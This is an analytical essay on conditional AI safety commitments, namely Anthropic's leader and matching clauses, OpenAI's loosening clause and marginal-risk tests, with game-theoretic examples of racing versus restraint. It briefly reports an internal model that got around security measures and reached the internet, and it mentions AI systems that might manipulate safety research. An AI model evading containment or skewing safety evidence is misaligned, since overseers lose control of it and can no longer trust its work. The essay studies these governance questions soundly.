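The case for these clauses is that strict safeguards may achieve little if only one developer keeps them. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, blocking them on OpenAI's model may not prevent any attacks. Strict safeguards also inconvenience honest users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for people doing defensive security work. If those users moved to a less careful rival, the safeguards might make the world slightly less safe. Anthropic makes a similar argument about a developer that pauses alone, though it says the situation it fears has "not yet arisen".

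This is a good argument about one developer when its rivals' behavior is fixed, but it can fail badly when every developer uses it. Suppose five equally capable models are available, attackers need only one, and the chance of a catastrophic attack is 10% whether one model is available or all five. Any developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would not reduce the risk, yet if all five withdrew theirs, the risk would fall to zero.

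If nobody had released such a model, the same test would have forbidden the first release, because it would have raised the risk from zero to 10%. A marginal-risk test therefore keeps the industry safe if it starts out safe, but gives no developer a reason to withdraw once dangerous models are widely available.

Anthropic's wording leaves some room to resist this. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If every developer had adopted the same policy, they could avoid those risks by stopping together, so on a strict reading none of them could make this argument. Each company could still reply that it can't control the others, so their risks are unavoidable from its point of view.

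The argument is also much weaker for AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. An attacker who finds one model blocked can switch to another, but a rival's failure to contain its model doesn't make containing your own less useful. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If only one developer stops, that chance falls by almost a fifth, to about 7.8%. OpenAI distinguishes between misuse and misaligned models when it chooses safeguards, but not in its adjustment clause.

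Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the total risk at the time, and five developers each release one model using the full allowance. The total rises to 1.1⁵, or about 1.6 times its starting level. After three rounds it is 1.1¹⁵, or about 4.2 times, although every release passed the test. This is the worst case under the rule, and real releases might add much less. To keep the total from more than doubling over those 15 releases, each would have to add less than about 4.7%.

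The total grows this fast because each developer measures its 10% against a level that its rivals have just raised. If they all used the original level as their baseline, fifteen additions of 10% would bring the total to 2.5 times the starting risk, which is lower but still far more than any single developer's test would show. Approval by Anthropic's board and trust wouldn't solve the problem if every company copied it, because each board would examine only its own company's addition. To control the total, developers would need to agree on a shared limit measured from a fixed date and on how to divide it, but neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's includes such a limit.

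## Promises that bind only the leader, or only when rivals are safe

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did and replaced it with narrower promises that depend on them. One, a leader clause, requires delay only while the developer is clearly ahead. Another, a matching clause, requires strong safeguards only if rivals have them too. Both are in Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and apply only to "highly capable" models, which can take over AI research or greatly speed it up.

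### What Appendix A requires

In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic says what it will do in three situations. Two involve a strong safety argument, meaning an evidence-based case that catastrophic risk from a system is contained.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or imminently will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong safety argument | When it has the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
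| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until it reduces risk at least as much as those competitors do | When it has matched them, or the evidence no longer holds |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or beat it, without necessarily delaying anything | When it has matched the safeguard |

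Anthropic thinks a strong safety argument for a highly capable model should show that users, even those backed by a powerful state, would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. It should show the same for malicious employees, including the chief executive, and show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence on this last point, because AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind the argument and could manipulate it.

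Anthropic isn't committed to delaying in the situation that looks most like a race, when a rival is close behind and at least one such rival can't make a strong safety argument. The leader clause doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and the matching clause doesn't apply because not every close rival can make that argument.

Uncertainty also favors going ahead. The leader clause binds Anthropic only if there is "clear evidence" that no rival is close, and Anthropic can stop waiting as soon as it no longer believes its lead is significant. The matching clause requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its best judgment.

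Anthropic may also pause in other cases, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic (2026) made this explicit in an April revision, explaining that it had always been free to pause. Because it isn't obliged to pause in these cases, rivals can't count on it to do so when they decide whether to hold back themselves.

The promise to copy better safeguards is the weakest of the three, but it can do some good even in a race, because it can work with only one careful rival. Suppose five developers each invent a different safeguard in a year, and each safeguard takes little time or money to adopt. If they all make this promise and keep it, each ends the year with five safeguards, even if none of them slows down. Safeguards that take a lot of either wouldn't spread this way.

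A developer may already influence its rivals' safety practices without a written promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic's chief executive asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, though this is Anthropic's own account of its influence.

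### What Anthropic activated in November 2026

Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models meet the threshold if they can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the pace it would see without much help from AI, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely.

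Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally make training nine times more effective each year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times more effective in a year. The company could double its researchers' productivity and still fall short of that pace, because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

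On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus and found that an earlier one had said only that the company "may imminently meet" it. A day before telling investors, Anthropic had reported, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. It based the November 10 decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

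Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold was already a close call in the summer. METR had access to Anthropic's unredacted August risk report and calculated that its figures implied a speedup of 1.97 times, just short of double. According to Zinner, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the researchers at both organizations who worked on the question thought it probably had not. The November decision is harder for outsiders to check because it rests on forecasts, some of which Anthropic has kept confidential.

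The company then announced, the day before its stock market debut, that it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. The summary didn't identify the part, but the most likely candidate is the set of measures that Anthropic had planned for this threshold. It had promised to attempt ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' behavior systematically, and have outsiders review its risk reports. None of these measures depends on rivals or requires a delay.

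It is less clear whether the leader clause also came into force. The clause covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a forecast could meet the first half of the trigger. But Anthropic hadn't said which future models it had in mind or when it expected them. The clause also requires clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

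On November 30, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause looks similar to what the leader clause requires but covers less, because the clause would have required Anthropic to delay development too if it lacked a strong safety argument.

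Amodei described Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and as first moves toward the legislation he was proposing. He wanted to slow AI development down but still thought stopping it was "infeasible and undesirable". The release pause is therefore better read as a use of Anthropic's freedom to act in other cases than as an application of either delay clause. It also went somewhat further than Mowshowitz (2026) had expected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

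### Why matching clauses lead to all or nothing

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, are all close to building a highly capable model and all have the matching clause. Each holds back only if both of the others do, and otherwise it races. This simplifies Anthropic's clause, which permits a developer to race in that case but doesn't require it.

| Developers restraining | What each developer does under the clause | Self-consistent? |
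|---|---|---|
| All three | Each sees two restraining rivals, so it restrains | Yes |
| Two | The two see a racer, so they start racing; the racer sees two restraining rivals, so it stops | No |
| One | It sees two racers, so it starts racing; the racers also see each other and continue | No |
| None | Each sees two racers, so it races | Yes |

With three or more developers, the only self-consistent outcomes are that all of them restrain themselves or that none does. If one is restraining itself, all its rivals must be too, because otherwise the clause would have released it.

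The two stable outcomes here follow from the wording of the promises, whereas in the assurance game they came from the payoffs. They would therefore be the same in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as developers complied. A matching clause protects a developer from having to hold back indefinitely while a rival races, which was Anthropic's main objection to its old promise. But it also means that one developer who races can release all the others.

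The clause can also push standards upward. Suppose a strong safety argument requires a score of 80 on the earlier 100-point scale for safeguards, and A scores 90, B 85 and C 80. Anthropic doesn't say whether it must match its strongest rival or the group as a whole, but if it means the strongest, B and C must delay until they reach 90. A developer could then delay its rivals by improving its own safeguards, which is a much better incentive than OpenAI's loosening clause creates.

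This stops working if C slips to 75. A and B then no longer have to match anyone, because one of their rivals can't make a strong safety argument. C still has to improve, because both its rivals can. In general, any developer that falls below 80 releases the others from having to match the strongest developer.

Google DeepMind attached a looser condition to its framework in February 2025. It said that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant organizations provide similar protection, and that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Anthropic's matching clause depends instead on the safety arguments rivals can make.

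If every developer adopted a sufficiently similar framework, Google DeepMind's condition would be met and would give the company no reason to hold back its own measures. Major Chinese developers still lacked frameworks in mid-2026, so Google DeepMind could say that the condition wasn't met. If every developer waited for the others before adopting anything, none of them would have to start.

### The order in which developers respond

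Suppose A and B hold back while C races. If all three check on one another at the same time and then act, they all end up racing after two rounds.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Restrains | Restrains | Races |
| After the first round | Races | Races | Restrains |
| After the second round | Races | Races | Races |

In the first round, A and B see C racing and start to race. C sees A and B holding back and stops, but too late to keep them from racing. In the second round, C sees A and B racing and starts again.

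If C moves first, it sees both rivals showing restraint and stops racing. A and B then have no reason to race, so all three end up showing restraint. If A or B moves first, it sees C racing and joins in. The other two then each have at least one racing rival, so all three end up racing.

If each of the three is equally likely to move first, the chance of ending in restraint is one in three. With five developers, one of them racing, it is one in five. If two or more are racing at the start, developers that move one at a time can't reach restraint, because each racer can cite another as its reason to keep racing.

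The order will probably be unfavorable, because A and B could resume training almost at once, while C might need months to build a strong safety argument. C could move faster if it hadn't yet developed a highly capable model, because if it stopped early enough, it might no longer count as a competitor that will "soon" have one. A waiting period before A and B could resume would also help, but Anthropic's clause doesn't include one.

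Even when every developer is holding back, a mistake can start a race. If there are three developers, each has to judge the safety arguments of two rivals, which makes six judgments. Suppose every argument is strong, and each judgment has an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With five developers there are 20 judgments, and the chance falls to about 12%, or 82% if each judgment is 99% reliable. A developer that wrongly decided a rival was unsafe would be free to race, and if the others responded before it corrected the mistake, they would race too.

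Good evidence about rivals is hard to get. Anthropic warned in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever kept going could take the lead (Quartz, 2026).

### A delay that shrinks with the lead

A promise that binds only the leader can get a developer to hold back before its rivals do, which a promise that binds only when rivals are safe can't. But the delay ends when the developer loses its lead, even if the safety work is unfinished.

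Suppose A is eight months ahead of B and needs 12 months to build a strong safety argument. B keeps working while A waits, so after five months A's lead is down to three months. Anthropic doesn't define "soon", but if it means within three months, A can no longer be confident that B won't soon have a highly capable model. A may then resume, with less than half the safety work done.

Suppose A leads by *L* months, "soon" means within *s* months, and the safety work takes *N* months. A then has to wait *N* months or *L* − *s* months, whichever is shorter, and doesn't have to wait if its lead is no longer than *s*. The leader clause therefore requires the most delay when the leader is far ahead, and none when two developers are level.

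Universal adoption doesn't change this by itself. If B also has a leader clause, it doesn't have to delay while it is behind, and once it catches up, neither developer has a lead. B might even work harder if it knows that A must wait.

A does better if its safety work takes only four months, because it finishes in time and still has a four-month lead. When B approaches the same capability, A already has a strong safety argument, so a matching clause would require B to catch up on safety before going further. If there are no other competitors, A's temporary restraint leads B to hold back too.

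A could slow down instead of stopping. If it worked at half speed while B continued at full speed, B would need 16 months to catch up instead of eight. But A would have made another eight months' worth of progress by then, so its safety work would have to cover a more dangerous model.

The developer judges its own lead, and it may have strong reasons to conclude that the lead is small. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. The leader clause would require Anthropic to delay just as that plan begins to work. In October, Anthropic said that policies against deploying dangerous models might have to address the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

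### When safety work takes longer than the lead

An economic model gives a rough idea of how long the lead might have to be. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling while ensuring that no stage of development arrives too late. The permitted delay represents a country's lead over its closest rival. If safety work takes longer than that, the regulator must either let the risk exceed the ceiling or let a stage arrive too late.

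In the model, risk comes both from running the current AI system and from moving to a stronger one. Safety research produces knowledge, *S*, that multiplies both risks by e^(−*S*), so adding about 0.69 to *S* halves them. But the regulator doesn't know how quickly research will add to *S*.

Gan's main scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. The regulator wants to keep the combined risk from three companies just under 5% a month, and the lead is 12 months.

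If development never paused, the risk just before the end would be about 24 times the ceiling. During a pause, developers would shift computing power from improving capabilities to safety research, which would cut later risk by about 17% for each month of the pause. At that rate, they would need to pause for 17.2 months to bring the risk down to the ceiling, about five months more than they have.

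The gap is much larger in a variant of the model where the productivity of safety research triples as AI improves, but half the knowledge gained at the start no longer applies to the final models. An immediate pause would come before the productivity gain and incur the full loss of knowledge, so it would have to last 35.5 months, almost three times the available lead. No later starting date satisfies both promises either.

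With a ceiling about three times as high, a 12-month pause can work in this variant, but only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then, too little of the research protects the final models, and afterward the risk has already passed the ceiling. A developer that waits for safety research to become more productive therefore has only about 2.3 months in which to begin the pause.

A different plan keeps both promises in the main scenario. Developers use all their computing power for safety research for the first 12 months, then develop at the original speed. Computing power doubles every six months, so by then they need only an eighth of it to keep up that speed, and they can use the rest for more safety research. This works even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes, but below 57% no plan can keep both promises. The drawback is that customers get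 no service for the full 30 months.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions that computing power keeps growing whatever the developers do, that the regulator can measure risk and enforce its rules, and that the rival arrives on a fixed date. The 75% risk is also a judgment, and a real rival might speed up if it saw the leader waiting. The most important result here, that some safety work may take longer than the lead lasts, doesn't depend on the exact figures. If that happens, Anthropic's leader clause drops the safety requirement and keeps the deadline.

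### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This promise could stop the leader's lead from shrinking. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

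This promise binds the developer that is behind, so it would complement a leader clause. In the earlier example, A needed 12 months for its safety work but was only eight months ahead of B. If B stopped competing and helped A, A could finish that work without losing its lead. A's willingness to wait would also give B some evidence that A was safety-conscious enough to deserve the help.

If every developer had both clauses, the result could be restraint even when the original lead was too short. But B would have to judge for itself that A was ahead and could be trusted with the technology. If A and B were level, neither would have to stop competing. And a third developer with no such promise could keep closing the gap while B helped A, until A's leader clause no longer required A to wait.

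## All the clauses in force at once: a worked example

Three invented developers, A, B and C, can show how the clauses work together over time. Each developer's best model has a capability score, and at 100 a model is dangerous enough to need a strong safety argument. A starts at 98, B at 90 and C at 88, and each gains 2 points a month. All the numbers are illustrative. The example also assumes that:

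- A strong safety argument takes 12 months of work, and nobody starts before reaching 100 unless the example says so. Once finished, it covers the developer's later models too.
- A developer that continues past 100 without an argument puts all its effort into capabilities and makes no progress on safety.
- "Soon" means within three months, and a lead of three months or less isn't significant.
- Everyone can see everyone else's scores and safeguards, and everyone complies with its own framework.

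A developer shows restraint if it stays at 100 until it has a strong safety argument, and races if it goes past 100 without one.

### Everyone adopts Anthropic's Appendix A

Suppose all three developers adopt Anthropic's leader and matching clauses. A reaches 100 in month 1, when B is still four months away, so the leader clause requires A to stop. A month later B is only three months away, so A may resume, though it has done only one of the twelve months of safety work. The table shows what happens if it does.

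| Month | A | B | C | What the clauses require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 90 | 88 | Nothing yet |
| 1 | 100 | 92 | 90 | A must stop, because B is four months away |
| 2 | 100 | 94 | 92 | Nothing, because B is now three months away |
| 3 | 102 | 96 | 94 | Nothing |
| 5 | 106 | 100 | 98 | Nothing, because B's rivals have no safety arguments |
| 6 | 108 | 102 | 100 | Nothing, because C's rivals have none either |

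Anthropic's clause also covers a model that the developer "will imminently develop". If "imminently" means within a month, A has to stop at 98 in month 0 and gets two months of safety work instead of one.

The matching clause doesn't start to apply when the leader clause lapses, because B will soon have a dangerous model and has no safety argument. When B and C reach 100, each can cite two rivals that have no safety argument. A must still do the security research and logging that Anthropic promised regardless of what its rivals do, but it can keep training meanwhile.

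So when developers are roughly level and none has strong safeguards, no clause in Appendix A requires any of them to stop. If all three had started at 98, A wouldn't have had to stop even for the one month. They could race as fast as they liked and still comply fully. Anthropic presents these commitments as a way to avoid an accidental race to the bottom "to the extent that other relevant AI developers prioritize safety" and can show it, but the developers in this example don't meet that condition.

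The three could also comply by waiting. A would finish its argument in month 13, B in month 17 and C in month 18, after a combined 36 months of waiting. The clauses would require only two of those months, A's first and C's last, and the other 34 would be voluntary. C's last month would be required because both of its rivals would have arguments by month 17, and C would have to match them.

### A 15-month lead

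Now suppose B starts at 68 and C at 66, so B reaches 100 in month 16 and C in month 17. A again stops in month 1, but B doesn't come within three months of the threshold until month 13, which gives A exactly the twelve months it needs.

B and C don't have to follow A's example. When B reaches 100, A has a strong safety argument, but C is one month away and does not have one. B can therefore continue, and when C reaches 100, it can cite B as its reason to continue too. B and C each release the other from the matching clause, even though A, the leader, has done everything the policy requires.

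Without C, B would have to wait, because its only rival, A, would have an argument. With C, Appendix A holds back all three only if C is 15 months behind B, as B is behind A. A would then finish in month 13, B in month 28 and C in month 43, so far apart that they would hardly be in a race to begin with.

### Safety work finished beforehand

A developer could start its safety work early and finish it by the time its model becomes dangerous. If the model's score rose 2 points a month, the developer would have to start when it reached 76. In the original close race, A would have passed that score 11 months before the example begins.

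If A alone has done this, it can go past 100 in month 1 without racing, because its safeguards are already adequate. But B and C still release each other when they arrive in months 5 and 6. If A and B have both done it, C must stop in month 6 and wait until month 18. If all three have done it, nobody has to wait.

The matching clause therefore binds only the last developer without a strong argument. In a group of five close rivals, four would need strong arguments before the fifth had to wait for its own. Early safety work is thus valuable mainly for its own sake, since one developer's argument puts no pressure on the others until nearly all of them have one.

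### One developer releases early

Suppose the lead is again 15 months, but C makes a breakthrough, jumps to 100 in month 4 and releases its model. C honestly believes its safeguards are adequate, but they aren't. A has been waiting since month 1 and has done three months of safety work.

Under Appendix A, A's duty ends at once, because it no longer has a lead. It doesn't have to match C, because C can't make a strong safety argument. B will reach 100 in month 16 and will be free to continue. One mistake by the developer in last place has removed a delay that would otherwise have lasted another nine months.

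### Everyone promises to stop unconditionally

With unconditional promises to stop, all three developers in the close race stop for a year. A stops from month 1 to month 13, B from month 5 to month 17, and C from month 6 to month 18. Between months 6 and 13 all three have a capability score of 100, but A is ahead on safety and resumes first. In month 18 the scores are 110, 102 and 100, compared with 134, 126 and 124 if nobody had stopped.

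No developer loses its place, because the delay is the same for all of them. The outcome is also restraint when the lead is 15 months, and B waits until month 28 and C until month 29. Safety work done beforehand shortens the wait.

With the early release, these promises put the developers who keep them at a disadvantage. A keeps its promise and waits until month 13, by which time C has reached 118. B also stops when it reaches 100. Although two of the three developers hold back, the world still has a dangerous, poorly protected model, and the company that made it is now 18 points ahead. When Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, it said it feared this situation.

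These results hold only if the developers promise to halt development. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deployment at its High threshold, but during development only at its higher Critical threshold. If all three developers promised only to hold back deployment, A could keep training and have an unreleased model at 124 by month 13.

### Everyone adopts OpenAI's loosening clause

Suppose all three developers adopt OpenAI's framework, and a score of 100 counts as Critical. In the close race, they follow the same timetable as they would under unconditional promises. A has to halt in month 1 because no rival has a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

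B could hardly use A's halted model to justify continuing in month 5. OpenAI's clause does cover systems that a rival has developed but not released, and A's safeguards are unfinished. But B would also have to show that continuing wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and that it was being more careful than a company that had stopped, and it would struggle to show either. The same reasoning applies to C in month 6.

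This is a better result than Appendix A gives, even though OpenAI's clause exists to let a developer lower its safeguards. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's old policy started from a high level of safeguards that the company could lower, while the new one starts from a lower level that it may have to raise. OpenAI's clause, like Anthropic's old policy, starts high. When no developer is ahead and none has yet done anything dangerous, a high starting point requires all of them to stop, while a low one doesn't require any of them to.

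The advantage disappears when C releases early. From month 4, A can cite C's model and lower its own requirements to just above C's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) warned that a single defector could set off a rapid drop of this kind.

An honest reading of OpenAI's conditions might still keep A from loosening its safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues, weaker safeguards at A would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers knew about C's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two models together. They considered the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The case for loosening is weaker still for loss of control, because A's model would add its own risk to that of C's. If A accepted these points, it would keep its safeguards unchanged until month 13. But A would make this judgment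 itself, while C was pulling further ahead.

### Each developer keeps its own kind of clause

Real developers have different frameworks. Suppose developer A has Anthropic's Appendix A, B has OpenAI's loosening clause, and C has Google DeepMind's framework as it stood in September 2025. Williams and colleagues report that Google DeepMind had by then removed the statement that its adoption of safeguards might depend on others. The company could still lower its security if a model's capabilities weren't meaningfully different from those of "publicly available models that have weaker security". For simplicity, assume that C would otherwise stop at 100.

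In the close race, the outcome depends on what A does in month 2, when its duty to delay ends. If A waits anyway, B and C have no careless rival to cite, and both have to stop when they reach 100. If A resumes, B can cite A's model in month 5, provided B meets OpenAI's other conditions. C can loosen its requirements once A or B has released a model with weaker security. If A and B only used their models internally, C would have to stay at 100 while they raced.

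The compulsory delay also depends on the order of the three developers. If the developer with OpenAI's clause leads and the one with Anthropic's races whenever it is free to, the leader must stop in month 1 and stays stopped until the developer with Anthropic's clause passes it and gives it a reason to loosen. That takes four months if the developer with Anthropic's clause is second, and five if it is third. When that developer leads, as in the original order, the compulsory delay is one month.

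With a 15-month lead, the mixture does better than universal adoption of Appendix A. A finishes its safety work in month 13. B must then stop at 100 under OpenAI's clause, because neither rival has a dangerous and poorly protected model. C stops a month later. The same happens in the close race if A has finished its safety work beforehand.

C's position would change if its framework used other companies' wording. Amazon's thresholds in 2025 concerned a model's uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools", and Microsoft compared its models with available open-weight ones. If C had a clause like Amazon's and A had already released a dangerous model, C could conclude that its own model added too little to cross the threshold. No requirement would then come into force, so C wouldn't need permission to loosen one.

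### The outcomes compared

"Either" in the table means that the developers can comply with their clauses whether they race or show restraint. The early release happens in month 4 of the race with the 15-month lead.

| Clauses | Close race | A leads by 15 months | Close race, but A has finished its safety work | A leads by 15 months, but C releases early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All promise to stop unconditionally | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint | A and B: restraint. C: racing |
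| All have OpenAI's loosening clause | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint | A and B: either, after A waits three months. C: racing |
| All have Anthropic's Appendix A | Either, after A waits one month | A: restraint. B and C: either | A: restraint. B and C: either | A and B: either, after A waits three months. C: racing |
| Each keeps its own kind | Either, after A waits one month | Restraint | Restraint | A and B: either, after A waits three months. C: racing |

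The only developer that any of these clause sets leaves racing for certain is C, which I assumed would make a mistake.

### What developers do when no clause applies

Each "either" in the table marks a case where the clauses allow developers to race or to hold back. If developers race whenever they are allowed to, every "either" becomes racing, and universal adoption of Appendix A delays the close race by one month. If they always wait for a strong safety argument, every "either" becomes restraint, but they would have waited even without the clauses.

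They might also wait to race until a rival goes past 100 without an argument. In the close race, A would then keep waiting after month 2, B would see A waiting and stop in month 5, and C would do the same in month 6. This habit has the same effect as a loosening clause, and the same weakness when C releases early.

Recent events suggest that developers sometimes wait even when no clause clearly compels them to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific security incident had prompted it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay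 for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. OpenAI had delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security measures and gained access to the internet.

These delays were costly, as both companies acknowledged, and they are evidence against assuming that a developer that is free to race always will. But they were short. If A added a voluntary six weeks to its compulsory month, it would resume with two and a half of the twelve months' work done. Anthropic could wait longer, and Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But in month 2, A believes that it can make its model safe and that it needs another 11 months to do so.

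Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable models. In the example, the wait is worth about 1 point, or less if other research continues in the meantime, and closing an 11-month gap would take many such waits.

A law could remove the choice. Amodei has proposed barring developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match. If the law covered training and applied to all three developers, it would put them in the first row of the table whatever their frameworks allowed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

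### How far the results depend on the numbers

The gap in Appendix A doesn't depend on how one defines "soon". In the close race, B reaches 100 four months after A. If "soon" means within one month, A has to wait three months. Even if A had to wait until B reached 100, it would wait only four months. If "soon" means within four months or more, A never has to wait.

The outcome depends much more on how long the safety work takes. If a strong argument took one month, A would finish in time even in the close race. If it took 24 months, A would need a lead of 27 months. The 12 months assumed here is a guess, but developers probably don't have such arguments ready. In September 2026, OpenAI called full safety cases for training an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

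The assumption that everyone gains 2 points a month probably understates how much a developer loses by waiting. Anthropic's threshold partly concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, so a developer past 100 might start gaining 4 points a month. If A resumed in month 2 at that rate, it would reach 116 by month 6, when B, having sped up in month 5, would be at 104. A's lead would have grown from 8 points to 12, whereas at a constant pace it would have shrunk to 6. A would therefore gain the most from resuming just when the clauses stopped requiring it to wait.

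The assumption of perfect information also makes Appendix A look better than it would in practice. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections before establishing whether the model needed them. If A could estimate B's arrival only to within a month, then in month 1 it would think B was three to five months away. That isn't clear evidence that B won't get there soon, so the leader clause would never come into force.

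Uncertainty has the opposite effect under OpenAI's clause, at least on paper, because a developer can't loosen its safeguards until it has rigorously confirmed that a rival is less careful. The three developers in the example also have no outside competitors. If a fourth company had already released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, A could have asked to loosen its requirements in month 1, and the second row of the table would read "either" from the start.

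## Whether profit-seeking developers would keep to restraint

In the worked example, every developer was assumed to comply with its framework. But a developer can rewrite its framework or ignore it, so restraint will last only if no developer expects to gain by abandoning it. In the two payoff tables near the start, each developer chooses only once. Real developers can respond when they see a rival speed up, and the prospect of that response can make restraint the better choice even when racing would be better in a one-time decision.

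### A race against a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-maximizing developers would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. Each developer chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. The model has no fixed unit of time, so this section uses years for clarity. A year at speed 1 adds 1 point of capability, and a year at half speed adds 0.5.

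Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a constant rate *g*, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the progress of safety research and of the institutions that have to cope with AI, and the developers can't speed it up.

Only the more capable developer affects the risk. There is no danger while its capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, disaster can strike at any time, and its rate, called the hazard, either stays constant or grows the further the developer's capability exceeds the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

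Until then, developer *i* earns profit at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, a one-point gain in capability raises a developer's profit by about 65%, and a one-point gain by its rival cuts it by about 26%. If both gain a point, each earns about 22% more. Development itself costs nothing, and developers discount future profits at a rate *r*.

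Fudenberg and Koh compare two sets of strategies. In the racing profile, both developers always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, what they do depends on their positions:

- Level developers race up to the safety threshold and then advance along it together at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up. If they are so far above it that waiting would cost too much, they race.
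- A developer that is behind races until it catches up. The leader does whatever is most profitable given that, which may mean waiting for the follower or racing on.

### When pacing pays

Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3. Suppose also that both developers start at the threshold and that the hazard is constant above it. If they pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1 a year. With a discount rate of 0.3, each developer's future profits are worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times its current annual profit.

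If both developers race, their profits grow twice as fast, at 0.2 a year, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits as a higher discount rate would. Joint racing is therefore worth 1/(0.1 + hazard). Pacing is better for both if the hazard is above 0.1, roughly a 10% chance of disaster in a year.

That alone doesn't make pacing an equilibrium, because a developer might gain more by racing while its rival still paced. If the rival never reacted, the racer's profits would be worth 1/(hazard − 0.05), which is 10 at a hazard of 0.15, compared with 5 from pacing.

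| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | One races and the rival never reacts | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 5 | 5.6 | 33.3 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 5 | 3.3 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 | Pacing only |

If developers had to choose once and for all, a hazard of 0.15 would put them in a prisoner's dilemma. But pacing can last when they can react to each other. In the pacing profile, a developer that falls behind starts racing at once, so a rival that breaks away gets the joint-racing payoff of 4 instead of 10.

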